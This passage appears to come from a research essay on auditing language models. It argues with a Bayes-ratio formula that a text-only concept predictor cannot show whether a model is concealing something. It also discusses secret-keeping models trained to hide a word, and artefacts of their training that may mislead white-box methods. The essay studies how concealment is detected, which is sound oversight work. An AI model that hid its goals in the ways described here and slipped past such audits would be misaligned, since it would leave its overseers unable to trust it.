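$$\frac{P(\text{conceals}\mid \text{text},\text{list})}{P(\text{honest}\mid \text{text},\text{list})} = \frac{P(\text{conceals}\mid \text{text})}{P(\text{honest}\mid \text{text})}\times\frac{P(\text{list}\mid \text{text},\text{conceals})}{P(\text{list}\mid \text{text},\text{honest})}$$

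The predictor uses only the text, so for a given transcript it produces the same list whether or not the model is honest. The last fraction is therefore 1, and the list doesn't change the odds that the model is honest. This means the absence of "test" or "deceive" from the list is no reason to trust the model.

The formula assumes an auditor who has already inferred everything she can from the text, and no real auditor has. The predictor's list can draw a real auditor's attention to something she overlooked. The secret-keeper that was hiding "gold" gave hints about Olympic victories and a substance that doesn't tarnish. If a predictor suggested "gold", she could check the guess with follow-up questions, and a wrong suggestion would waste only a few queries. This is the main argument for the predictor, and it resembles Nanda's case for using the lens to generate hypotheses. But the untrained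 language model can also suggest "gold". The predictor is useful here only if it makes good suggestions that the untrained model doesn't, which the experiment with auditors would measure.

Developers might try to fix the problem by adding secret-keeping models, such as those Cywiński and colleagues have released, to the source models. But in an earlier version of their study, two kinds of model were trained only on conversations related to the secret. This skewed the models' activations towards it and made white-box methods seem unrealistically good at finding the secret word. A predictor trained on readouts from such models might learn side effects of the artificial training that may be absent from a model that learned to conceal something in another way.

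If the argument about unusual models is right, an auditor should not use the predictor to clear a model of suspicion or to explain a surprising action, because a closed model is most likely to differ from the source models when it does something surprising. She can still use it to describe what is typical, for example that most open models that answer "eight" have "spider" in their readouts. If the defence is right too, she can use its suggestions to choose which transcripts to read first, what to ask the model next, and where to apply a lens if she later gets access to the activations.

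The predictor's bias towards ordinary concepts could even help an auditor choose which transcripts to investigate. Suppose it gives "spider" a probability of 0.9, but the closed model still answers "eight" after the story about ten-legged spiders. The mismatch suggests that the model may have reached its answer by a different route from most open models. No one appears to have tested the predictor for this use, which would need the same calibration on open models.
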